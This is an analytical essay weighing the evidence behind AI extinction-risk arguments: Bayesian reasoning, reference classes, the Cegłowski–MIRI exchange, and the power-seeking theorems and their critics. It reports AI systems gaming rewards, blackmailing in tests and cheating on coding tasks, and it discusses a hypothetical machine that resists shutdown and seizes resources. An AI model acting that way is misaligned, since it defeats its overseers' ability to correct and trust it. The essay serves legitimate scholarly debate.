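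Maciej Cegłowski opens his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) with an example of an extraordinary claim. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos examined the claim because of its consequences, and they rejected it after working through the nuclear reactions and finding a satisfactory margin of safety.

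An author who says that he alone can save humanity is making a separate and very improbable claim, since he is one of eight billion people. That claim can be false even if his theory is right. Self-importance is presumably more common among people with wrong theories, which is why Baez's crackpot index assigns 40 points for comparing oneself to Galileo and alleging a modern Inquisition, but nobody has measured how much more common it is. An author's self-importance matters less once someone has understood the argument.

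### Hume and Sagan

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, while discussing visits from aliens. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had published nearly the same words two years earlier. The idea goes back at least to 1748, when the philosopher David Hume argued that no testimony can establish a miracle unless the testimony being false would be even more miraculous than the event.

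Hume's test follows from Bayes' rule. Let *q* be the probability of the event before anyone reports it. A witness reports it with probability *a* if it happened and *b* if it didn't. After the report, the event is more likely than not only if

*qa* > (1 − *q*)*b*

Since *a* can't exceed 1, *b* must be smaller than *q*/(1 − *q*), which is almost the same as *q* for a rare event. So the false report must be rarer than the event. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, and one that starts at 1 to 999,999 needs a ratio of 999,999.

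Evidence that is extraordinary in this sense can look ordinary. Richard Price, who published Bayes' work after Bayes died, answered Hume with the example of a lottery. Suppose there are ten million tickets and a newspaper misprints the winning number once in a hundred draws. A misprint could be any of 9,999,999 wrong numbers, so the chance of printing a particular one by mistake is about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is then about 990 million, and a single newspaper report raises the odds that the printed number won from about 1:10,000,000 to 99:1.

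A man who says he holds the winning ticket is less convincing than the newspaper, because a liar would always say that his own number had won. If one ticket holder in a thousand would lie about it, the odds that he has won are only about 1 to 10,000. Someone who invents a danger is more like the ticket holder than the newspaper, since the end of the world is an obvious danger to pick.

People can accept Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and still disagree about how probable a claim is to begin with. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked the philosopher David Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. Thorstad, who doubts that AI is likely to cause human extinction, replied, "By extraordinary, I just mean implausible." He admitted that this mostly takes the two sides back to their prior probabilities. If one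 person starts at odds of 1 to 9 and another at 1 to 9,999, the second needs evidence about 1,100 times stronger to reach even odds.

### Scores for the six texts

The table's improbability scores are rough and refer to what readers knew when each text appeared. A text does better if it says what would happen under stated conditions than if it predicts that those conditions will arise by a certain date. Omohundro's paper is an example of the first kind. The encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* summarises it as saying that goal-driven systems, by their nature, cause trouble when designers build them without special precautions.

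| Text | Consequences | Improbable at the time? | Personal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Very large: "the last invention that man need ever make" | The mechanism less so, the date very | None claimed |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | Very large: "the future of humanity" | Very, with nanotechnology soon and "apotheosis" to follow | Mixed |
| Omohundro (2008) | Large: harm "without special precautions" | Moderately; conditional on the design | None claimed |
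| Yudkowsky (2008) | Very large: a global catastrophe | Moderately; warns against the "giant cheesecake fallacy" | Little |
| Chalmers (2010) | Very large: "ever-greater levels of intelligence" | Moderately; depends on numbered premises | None claimed |
| Bostrom (2014) | Largest: joy that "could fill and refill the Earth's oceans every second" | The core moderately, the vivid scenes very | None claimed |

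All six texts make claims with large consequences, so a reader who rejected texts for that alone would read none of them. They differ more in how much the reader has to believe. Yudkowsky claims less by avoiding what he calls the giant cheesecake fallacy, the assumption that a powerful machine will do something just because it could. In 2001 he claimed much more, writing that cracking the protein folding problem would be enough for an AI to obtain nanotechnology, and describing a machine that might act as a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and this has not led to an AI obtaining nanotechnology, though he may have meant the harder skill of designing proteins at will.

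Each extra prediction makes a story less probable. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving and nanotechnology had a 20% chance of following it, the chance of both would be 2%. But the warning about AI risk depends only on the predictions that lead to the danger, and in 2001 Yudkowsky called material abilities like nanotechnology "probably not truly necessary".

Yudkowsky's score for personal importance is mixed because the same document contains evidence both ways. It opens with praise from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who credits the Singularity Institute with starting to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. But Yudkowsky also writes in it that anyone able to build an AI on an ordinary computer of the day would be "vastly smarter than I am", and that his speculations may be as wrong as any that people would have made a million years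 ago. Bostrom warns in his preface that many of his book's points are probably wrong, which would add little to his score on Baez's index.

### Good's claim without a doubtful author

Readers can consider the size of the claim in Good's 1965 paper almost separately from its author's credibility, since nobody could call Good a crank. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes Good's Cambridge doctorate, his wartime codebreaking beside Alan Turing, and a 1960 request from IBM to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Good still expected some resistance, writing that his remarks "might appear fanciful to some readers".

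Good makes the case for an intelligence explosion in only a few pages near the front of his paper. Most of the rest deals with how a machine might recall information and represent meaning. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his estimate that computers would soon send pulses about a million times faster than the brain, from which he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a great many things in parallel. That part has aged rather well, but a reader who stopped at the opening sentence would have missed it.

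Such a reader would also have missed the weakest step in Good's argument. He thought it "fairly probable" that people who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He may have been wrong about the factor of two, but the claim is specific enough for an engineer to dispute.

In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, Good wrote a note about his own life in the third person. He had once written that human survival depended on building the machine, but in the note he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. People can cite the same eminent statistician for both conclusions, so although his standing is a good reason to read him, it can't show which conclusion is right.

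### Cegłowski's robed visitors

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that some people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years and everyone must prepare. You question them for an hour, and they answer every objection and completely persuade you. If you take the *inside view* and consider only the arguments, you should join them. The *outside view* considers form and context, and on that view you should conclude that they are a cult, because they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

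Cegłowski makes both inside and outside arguments against AI risk. He thinks the outside arguments should make people hesitate even if they find the case for superintelligence persuasive. He says that some believers are clever enough to out-argue almost anyone, and that he knows from listening to late-night radio about UFOs that he is easy to persuade.

The main reason to doubt the visitors is that many people have announced that a UFO was coming, and none has come. Their robes matter less than they seem to. You would check the cooker if the same visitors said they could smell gas, and you still wouldn't act on the UFO announcement if it came from a man in a good suit. The robes help you recognise which kind of claim you are hearing.

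Cegłowski calls the claimed stakes grandiose. He quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom says that if a teardrop of joy represented the happiness of each possible future life, the teardrops could refill the oceans every second for an immense time. Cegłowski calls "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism. He says people under communism heard similar arguments for putting up with shortages until the world had been fixed.

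In its 2017 reply, MIRI grants that it would be surprising to find ourselves living at a pivotal time, but argues that pivotal times have existed and that enough evidence should eventually persuade people that they are in one. This answers a complaint about the importance of the present, but Cegłowski's complaint was slightly different. A better answer to him is that the probabilities people give are usually not tiny. Even Garfinkel, a critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts, put the risk at a few per cent.

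Cegłowski argues that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion. He compares superintelligence to a god that programmers build for themselves, which would be all-knowing, all-powerful, and either benevolent or a devil. He adds that the cause urgently needs money, and he counts four ways believers expect to become immortal. MIRI replies that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and results.

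I think the comparison with religion has a limited use. If people are drawn to an idea because it offers eternal life, many would believe it whether or not it was true, so the number of believers is weaker evidence for it. But that gives no reason to think the idea is false, just as the wish for a cure doesn't show that a new drug fails.

The third charge is that AI risk comes with what Cegłowski calls "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", including belief in tiny machines that can make anything, minds copied into computers, the resurrection of the dead and the conquest of the galaxy. MIRI replies that beliefs that often go together are still separate beliefs. Someone can worry about AI while thinking that nanotechnology is impossible and that colonising the galaxy would be a waste. MIRI adds that an accurate forecast at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have had to include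 some extreme-sounding predictions. Both points are fair, but someone whose extreme predictions were wrong could also make the second.

MIRI answered his other outside charges too, including that nobody can test the idea by experiment:

| Charge | Cegłowski's complaint | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Megalomania | Clever people use the fear of a takeover as an excuse to try to take over first | Developers should give early systems modest, limited goals |
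| Comic-book ethics | Believers imagine a few lone heroes saving the world | More researchers should work on the problem, whoever gets the credit |
| Simulation fever | Believers conclude that we live in a computer simulation and lose their grip on reality | The simulation idea is doubtful and has no bearing on AI safety |
| Data hunger | Believers want companies to collect as much data as possible | Views on AI risk don't change what counts as ethical data collection |
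| Rewards for craziness | Enthusiasts give more credit to more outlandish ideas | Researchers engage more with Bostrom than with the wilder futurist Ray Kurzweil |
| AI cosplay | Believers start to manipulate people as their imagined machine would | They seem no worse than other programmers, and character is a poor guide to research priorities |
| Alchemy | People understand minds as poorly as alchemists understood matter | Some mysteries, such as consciousness, may not matter to how machines solve problems |

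Several of these complaints are about how believing in AI risk affects people, but a true belief can have bad effects. MIRI's example is that nobody would set the nuclear security budget by the temperament of the physicist Leo Szilard. MIRI's answer on megalomania misses the point, though, because it discusses the goals of machines, when Cegłowski was worried about the ambitions of people. The charge of alchemy is an argument about the subject itself. If it is right, people should be less confident both that advanced AI will be safe and that it will be dangerous.

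### Choosing a reference class

To find a base rate, a reader has to put the claim in a group of similar claims, called its *reference class*. The AI risk argument fits into several, including prophecies of a sudden end to the world as people know it. MIRI accepts that such prophecies have a long tradition and that most of the people who believed them were wrong and often harmed themselves. If there have been 200 such prophecies and all failed, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next one a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

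The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Looking at other species partly avoids this problem. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that many species last for millions of years, and that he could name only one mammal that had died out in a pandemic, a rat on a single island. A species that lasts a million years faces an average extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. This figure is a better guide to the risk from volcanoes than to the risk from AI, because no other mammal has designed a machine that might outthink it.

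MIRI uses a reference class of large changes that did happen, citing Robin Hanson's list of four earlier turning points: animal minds, human beings, agriculture and industry. This class doesn't give a clear number either. If people have existed for about 300,000 years, agriculture and industry are two transitions in 3,000 centuries, or one every 1,500 centuries. Counting only from the start of agriculture, about 10,000 years ago, leaves industry as one transition in 100 centuries, a rate 15 times higher.

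Prophecies and technological changes bear on different parts of the argument, so neither has to serve as the comparison for all of it. The record of technology helps in judging the forecast that AI will transform the world, and the record of disasters helps in judging the warning that the transformation would go badly. To take invented figures, if the forecast has a 20% chance of coming true, and the warning has a 5% chance of being right if it does, the chance of both is 1%. People survived the transformations brought by agriculture and industry, which supports a low figure for the warning. A proponent would reply that many other species did not survive the arrival of humans, a more intelligent competitor.

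Past cases form a good reference class if the reason they turned out as they did also applies to the new case. Prophets who worked out a date from scripture failed because scripture doesn't contain such dates. An argument about how machines design other machines may appeal to the same hopes and fears, but it uses a different method, so the prophets' failures are only weak evidence against it.

The dangers that Yudkowsky's circle predicted by reasoning about future technology are a more relevant class, but a less comfortable one for proponents. Pierson told Thorstad that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before COVID, though she named nanotechnology as a possible miss. Thorstad objected that they had warned of pandemics that could end humanity, and that COVID was not one. He also counted Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast against them, and said that Yudkowsky had founded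 his institute to build a superintelligence that would prevent a nanotechnology disaster. This class contains very few predictions, and people disagree about whether even those count as successes.

MIRI points out that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers by citing earlier failures would have lost. Still, in 1900 it would have been sensible to bet against a random inventor with a flying machine. By 1902 the Wrights had tested wings in a wind tunnel and flown gliders, and their results gave anyone who knew about them a good reason to stop grouping the brothers with other hopeful inventors.

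People can also reduce cheating by agreeing on the class before anyone works out its rate. If several classes still seem reasonable, they can give a range of rates. Even a wide range may be enough to decide whether to read. Ten hours of reading is worthwhile if *V* exceeds 2,000 hours at a rate of 0.5%, or 100,000 hours at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Pascal's mugging

The rule for reading has a loophole. A claim is worth reading if *V* is greater than *T*/*p*, so anyone free to choose *V* can always make a claim pass by choosing a large enough value.

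Yudkowsky called this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and Bostrom published a version in a philosophy journal two years later. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it sensible to bet on God even at long odds. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger asks for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You think he is lying, but you can't be certain. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, he can threaten a trillion times as many people.

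Raising the threat stops working only if its probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. Hanson suggested why the probability might fall that fast. If one person could decide the fate of *N* others, few people could be in that position, so the prior probability of being that person should be about 1/*N*. The average number of lives at stake then stays near one, however large *N* becomes. The drawback is that a person who really was in that position would need an enormous amount of evidence to believe it.

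The same arithmetic appears in serious arguments about the future. Pierson and Gibert describe a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill in which lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves more lives on average than the best health charities can. With 10³⁰ future people, the average gain would be 10²² lives. If the calculation overestimated the change in probability by a factor of a billion, the average gain would still be ten trillion lives.

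A reader can close the loophole by capping the stakes. Suppose she counts no claim as worth more than 100,000 hours of her time, a little over one working life. She would never spend ten hours on a claim with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, whatever its author promises. This protects her time, but it treats the death of a village and the death of everyone as equally important. She would also ignore an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth, even if astronomers had calculated that figure from its orbit.

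Alternatively, the reader can demand a reason for the probability that doesn't depend on the claimant's word or on the size of the stakes. The asteroid passes this test because anyone can measure its orbit. The mugger offers only his word, so he fails however many people he threatens. I think this is the better rule, because it stops him without making the reader indifferent to large disasters. It works less well for new dangers, where the only available reason may be an argument she hasn't read. She can partly solve this by reading the argument in stages, or by asking someone who has read it and has nothing to gain.

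Thorstad thinks the large estimates for AI lack such a reason. Researchers have studied asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war and found that each is unlikely to cause extinction, so people who expect a high total risk have to attribute most of it to AI. Suppose someone starts by estimating a 10% risk of extinction this century, with one percentage point from AI and nine from everything else. If she rules out everything else, about 1% remains. She could move the other nine points to AI only if she had separate evidence that the total was 10%.

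He is also unimpressed by averages of expert forecasts. If nine people put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, almost entirely because of that one person. That is a good reason to distrust an average, but the one person may still have had a better argument than the other nine.

Even a large and probable danger doesn't justify spending unless somebody can do something useful about it. Thorstad imagines a rich American foundation in the 1930s that stops feeding the unemployed to help future generations. He doubts it would have foreseen the Second World War, and thinks it might well have paid for eugenics.

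Reading takes far fewer resources than running a foundation, so the stakes don't have to be astronomical to justify spending ten hours on the six texts. In the earlier invented example, the claim that had failed four overlapping checks needed a *V* of 8,920 hours, well below the cap of 100,000. That is about four and a half years of one person's work. A reader who thought learning that the argument was right would be worth that much could ignore future galaxies and all the happiness they might contain, and still find it worth an evening or two.

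## Missing formalism

The six texts are largely ordinary prose. Baez and Aaronson both count missing equations or proofs against an author, which is reasonable in their subjects because a reader can usually point to the line where a faulty formal argument goes wrong.

A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 starts with two equal numbers, *a* and *b*, neither of them zero:

1. *a* = *b*
2. *a*² = *ab* (multiply both sides by *a*)
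3. *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*² (subtract *b*²)
4. (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*) (factorise)
5. *a* + *b* = *b* (divide by *a* − *b*)
6. 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1

The mistake is in line 5, which divides by *a* − *b*. Since *a* equals *b*, this is division by zero, which is undefined. Once a reader points this out, the author has no grounds to dispute it.

Mistakes in prose are harder to pin down, partly because words can change meaning during an argument. Someone might argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a clever machine will want power, so it will try to take power from people. At the start "power" means being able to get things done, and by the end it means ruling over others. A reader may sense that something is wrong without finding where, and the author can always reply that he meant something else.

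### Formal, precise and testable

A claim is formal if its author states it in symbols or definitions, with fixed rules for getting from one line to the next. It is precise if people can agree on what would make it true, and testable if an observation could count against it. Claims in physics often have all three properties, but a claim can have one without the others.

A warning can be precise and testable without any mathematics, as when an inspector says that a bridge will collapse if two loaded lorries cross it together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" people and machines apply to it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity, so this equation is not a precise claim. A theorem about perfectly rational agents can be formal and precise, but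 no experiment could count against it, because it covers only what follows from its assumptions.

People have also given sound warnings about technology in prose. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, Alexander Fleming warned that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria. He described a Mr X who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and infects his wife with bacteria that have become resistant, so the drug fails and she dies. Fleming was right about resistance. But Paul Ehrlich also used prose to predict in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he was wrong. Fleming's advantage was that scientists had already made bacteria resistant in the laboratory.

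Mathematics can settle a forecast only when people know the laws that govern the subject. Physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because, as Cegłowski put it, the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood". Nobody had such laws for minds in 2008, so an author who filled a chapter on AI with equations would have had to make up most of the quantities. Economists and mathematicians had been studying ideal goal-seekers since the 1940s, though, so it was more reasonable to ask for mathematics in one part of the AI risk argument, the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

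### Scores for the six texts

| Text | Mathematics | Precision | What would count against it | Formalism check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Some, but none in the case for an intelligence explosion | Moderate; he defines the machine | The century ending without such a machine, as it did | Partial |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | Hardly any | Low; many newly coined terms | Little, until someone builds such an AI | Fail |
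| Omohundro (2008) | Hardly any; borrows ideas from economics | Moderate; he names each drive | Advanced systems without the drives | Fail |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Hardly any | Mixed | Little in the short term | Fail |
| Chalmers (2010) | Hardly any | High; numbered premises and defined terms | Centuries without human-level AI | Partial |
| Bostrom (2014) | A few formulas | Mixed | Some claims about existing methods; little else | Partial |

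Chalmers is the hardest to score. A philosopher would probably pass him because readers can test his argument line by line, but a physicist looking for equations would fail him.

None of the six texts passes this check outright, so a strict reader would discard them all, including the three by authors with good academic posts. The check therefore does little to distinguish between the texts. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject writes prose, whether they are right or wrong, failing the check has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

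### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His main argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

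It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line holds only if nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy how it works. He added that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve. Programming and machine learning seem to be such methods, unlike ordinary reproduction, since parents can't have cleverer children by trying harder.

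The third premise requires each generation of machines to be better at designing the next, by an amount that doesn't shrink too quickly. If, for example, every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more capable than the first. An opponent who expects the gains to shrink like this can deny the third premise and accept the rest.

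The argument is precise but hard to test, because a sceptic might have to wait centuries and could then be told that something had prevented the predicted outcome. It also concludes only that very intelligent machines will exist. Chalmers discussed their values and how to contain them later in the article, but less formally. So the most carefully stated argument in the six texts supports the forecast of superintelligence rather than the warning about it.

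### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro argued for the warning informally. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess. It could play better with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them, even if they belong to other people. Omohundro called such tendencies *drives*.

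The story is easy to follow, but it doesn't state its assumptions, so a critic has to work them out. The robot must look far ahead and understand that people can switch it off. It must also care only about chess, since even a slight dislike of theft might stop it from taking computers. Omohundro said that designers could counteract the drives, but he didn't show how hard this would be, and there is little reason to worry if a simple fix would work.

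Proponents later admitted that much of their literature was informal. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report for AI researchers on how their work might affect the risk of human extinction. They described much of the existing writing on the risk as "still informally written, non-technical", or not explicitly about extinction, and knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction risk at length.

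Critch and Krueger suggested several historical reasons for the lack of formal work. Computer scientists weren't used to writing about the harm their inventions might do. Researchers whose work might help prevent extinction preferred to use smaller, present-day problems as examples because they were concrete. The idea had first become popular through science fiction, which put some academics off. If so, the lack of formal work was partly a result of earlier dismissal, and sceptics who cited it as a reason for dismissal were partly counting the same thing twice. But some of the questions were also hard to state mathematically.

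### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Andrew Critch also helped turn part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what a perfect goal-seeker would do if nobody knew its goal. The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021.

Suppose a machine comes to a junction. If it turns left, it switches off for good. If it turns right, it enters a room where it can settle permanently in one of three places, A, B or C. Its goal gives the four possible endings the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and it chooses its route only to reach the ending with the highest value. There are 24 possible orders. Being off has the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the machine turns right. So three-quarters of these goals lead it to avoid being switched off, although none of them includes survival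 as an aim.

Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this for a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a machine moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. One version compares two choices that lead to separate regions. If the options in one region include a copy of those in the other, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the region with more options. They defined the power of a state *s* as

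POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the machine can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger for a more patient machine. The average is over possible goals. If the value of each ending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The entrance to the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

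In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost dies and can do nothing more, while a living player can still reach thousands of endings. The theorems imply that a perfect player would avoid immediate death under most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of those rewards are nothing like the game's real score.

By working formally, the researchers also found that a perfect goal-seeker doesn't always tend to choose more power, an exception that an informal writer could easily have missed. In their small example, one route leads to three endings and has a power of 3/4. Another leads more quickly to two of the same endings and has a power of 2/3. The goal-seeker takes the first route only if the ending that the second route can't reach is the best one, which is true for a third of the goals.

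*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cautions in its conclusion that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems cover agents that pursue their goals perfectly and can see everything relevant about their surroundings, and real systems seldom do either. The researchers expected their main conclusions to carry over to other systems and conjectured that machines would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they proved neither claim.

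In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the machine is perfect. They showed that similar tendencies can arise whenever someone can redirect a decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing its settings. Other proponents welcomed the mathematics, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the 2021 theorems as a formal statement of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal.

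### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, the philosopher who doubted the large estimates of extinction risk, first criticised these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and developed his criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts the proofs but denies that they support the AI risk argument.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second, stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The AI risk argument needs a third, much stronger claim, that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

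His main complaint is that the theorems don't show that a machine would try to take over. The result about shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a machine could seek that in order to save whales. The step from the theorem to the conclusion is still written in English, and "power" changes meaning there in the way mathematicians worry about in prose.

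Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the junction example, suppose Dreamland has nine places to settle and the room still has three. The best ending is then in Dreamland for nine goals out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most machines would go there. If so, people could avoid the danger by adding more harmless states. But if a clever machine would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

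He also doubts that counting rearranged goals reveals much about real machines. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became that person. If he added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Designers don't pick a machine's goals by shuffling numbers either.

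Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this in 2021, noting that designers usually try to specify a good goal and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. Turner went much further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems.

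Turner's memo borrows an example from the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Someone trains a neural network on a sample of four-digit additions. Almost all functions that fit the sample perfectly give wrong answers on new sums, so someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail. In practice such networks learn to add, because training favours some functions over others. Turner limited his criticism to systems that nobody deliberately trains to act on their own, and agreed in the comments that training systems at length to do so could be a very bad idea.

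Turner also found what he considered a definite mistake in an argument written in prose. Bostrom had written in 2014 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward. Turner called this nonsense, because in modern methods the reward mainly controls how strongly training changes the network. A critic can find a definite mistake in prose when the author is specific enough about how something works.

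### A partial defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thought the critics had missed something. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he used a more general model than the earlier theorems did, one that lets an agent value final outcomes in any way. He assumed that the agent's goals were random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and showed that power is then a convergent goal in several senses.

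He also proved a limit on this, which is that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Whether a boat or a library card gives someone more power, for example, depends on whether they want to reach an island or to read. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a chance of almost absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could get the one it most wanted, whatever its goals.

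Tarsney doesn't claim that this completes the AI risk argument, which also needs the premise that developers can't be confident of training an unwanted tendency out of a machine. He isn't sure how hard that training will be. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't cite this defence. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since Thorstad concedes that power is useful for many goals and Tarsney concedes that a machine's training may matter more.

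Some people think the mathematics was never necessary. In *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a Less Wrong discussion, one person pointed out that everyone expected unsupported objects to fall long before anyone had equations for gravity. That is true, but those people had seen many objects fall. People have seen other people seek power, which is some evidence about machines, though Thorstad would reply that hardly any of those power-seekers tried to rule the world.

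### Can anyone test the argument?

In 2016, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He also thought nobody had defined intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could keep increasing it, and he distrusted people who reach strange conclusions through long chains of abstract reasoning. Such chains are less reliable than they seem. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

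Nobody could test the complete argument in 2016, and nobody can test it safely now, but researchers soon began to test parts of it. Thorstad describes several results from 2017 to 2022. One agent lost points for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. A system that earned rewards for raising the top of a red Lego brick turned the brick on its end instead of stacking it on a blue one. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when there were plenty of them and ignored the chests. These experiments show that machines can learn something other than what their designers wanted. Thorstad objects that many of them used very simple systems and that none came close to the kind of failure the AI risk argument depends on.

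The dispute resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the book's methods closer to theology than science. The three have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They open by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

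They complain that the main chapter on why machines would have the wrong goals contains a conversation between two aliens and a series of scenes at an imaginary AI company, but effectively no research on real systems. They want a theory that makes predictions about the systems people already have, rather than evidence from an actual superintelligence. They argue that the theory would most naturally predict that current AI plots to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it doing so. They wrote this before the 2026 incidents involving AI agents.

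Yudkowsky and Soares argued that friendly conversation is weak evidence, because companies train a chatbot until it talks that way. They have a point. If a helpful machine and a pretending one would both sound friendly after such training, the friendliness has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same problem affects Thorstad's small test, in which he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible reasons. The answer shows that the model understands the objection, but is weaker evidence of what it would do.

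Barnett and colleagues reply that people could explain away any good behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without a specific reason. This is also fair, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to name an observation that would make them less worried.

They did list bad behaviour that they think supports their view, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail and cheat, so these cases support a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But people do almost everything, including seizing power and killing one another, so this theory is also difficult to refute. The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what an alien drive would look like.

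When the essay appeared on the effective altruism forum, one reader replied that some arguments about future machines have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour might not appear until the machines are very capable. The reader added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a test, people dismiss it as artificial. Another pointed out that a machine wouldn't need alien goals to be dangerous, since a selfish person who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Both replies are reasonable, though the first explains why evidence might be scarce without providing any.

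### Machines that write proofs

Until recently, someone who could write twenty pages of competent mathematics had usually studied the subject for years, so the style was some evidence that the author knew the subject. AI systems have weakened this connection. In the earlier invented example, passing a check had a likelihood ratio of 7. If 95% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones can pass with a chatbot's help, the ratio falls to about 1.06.

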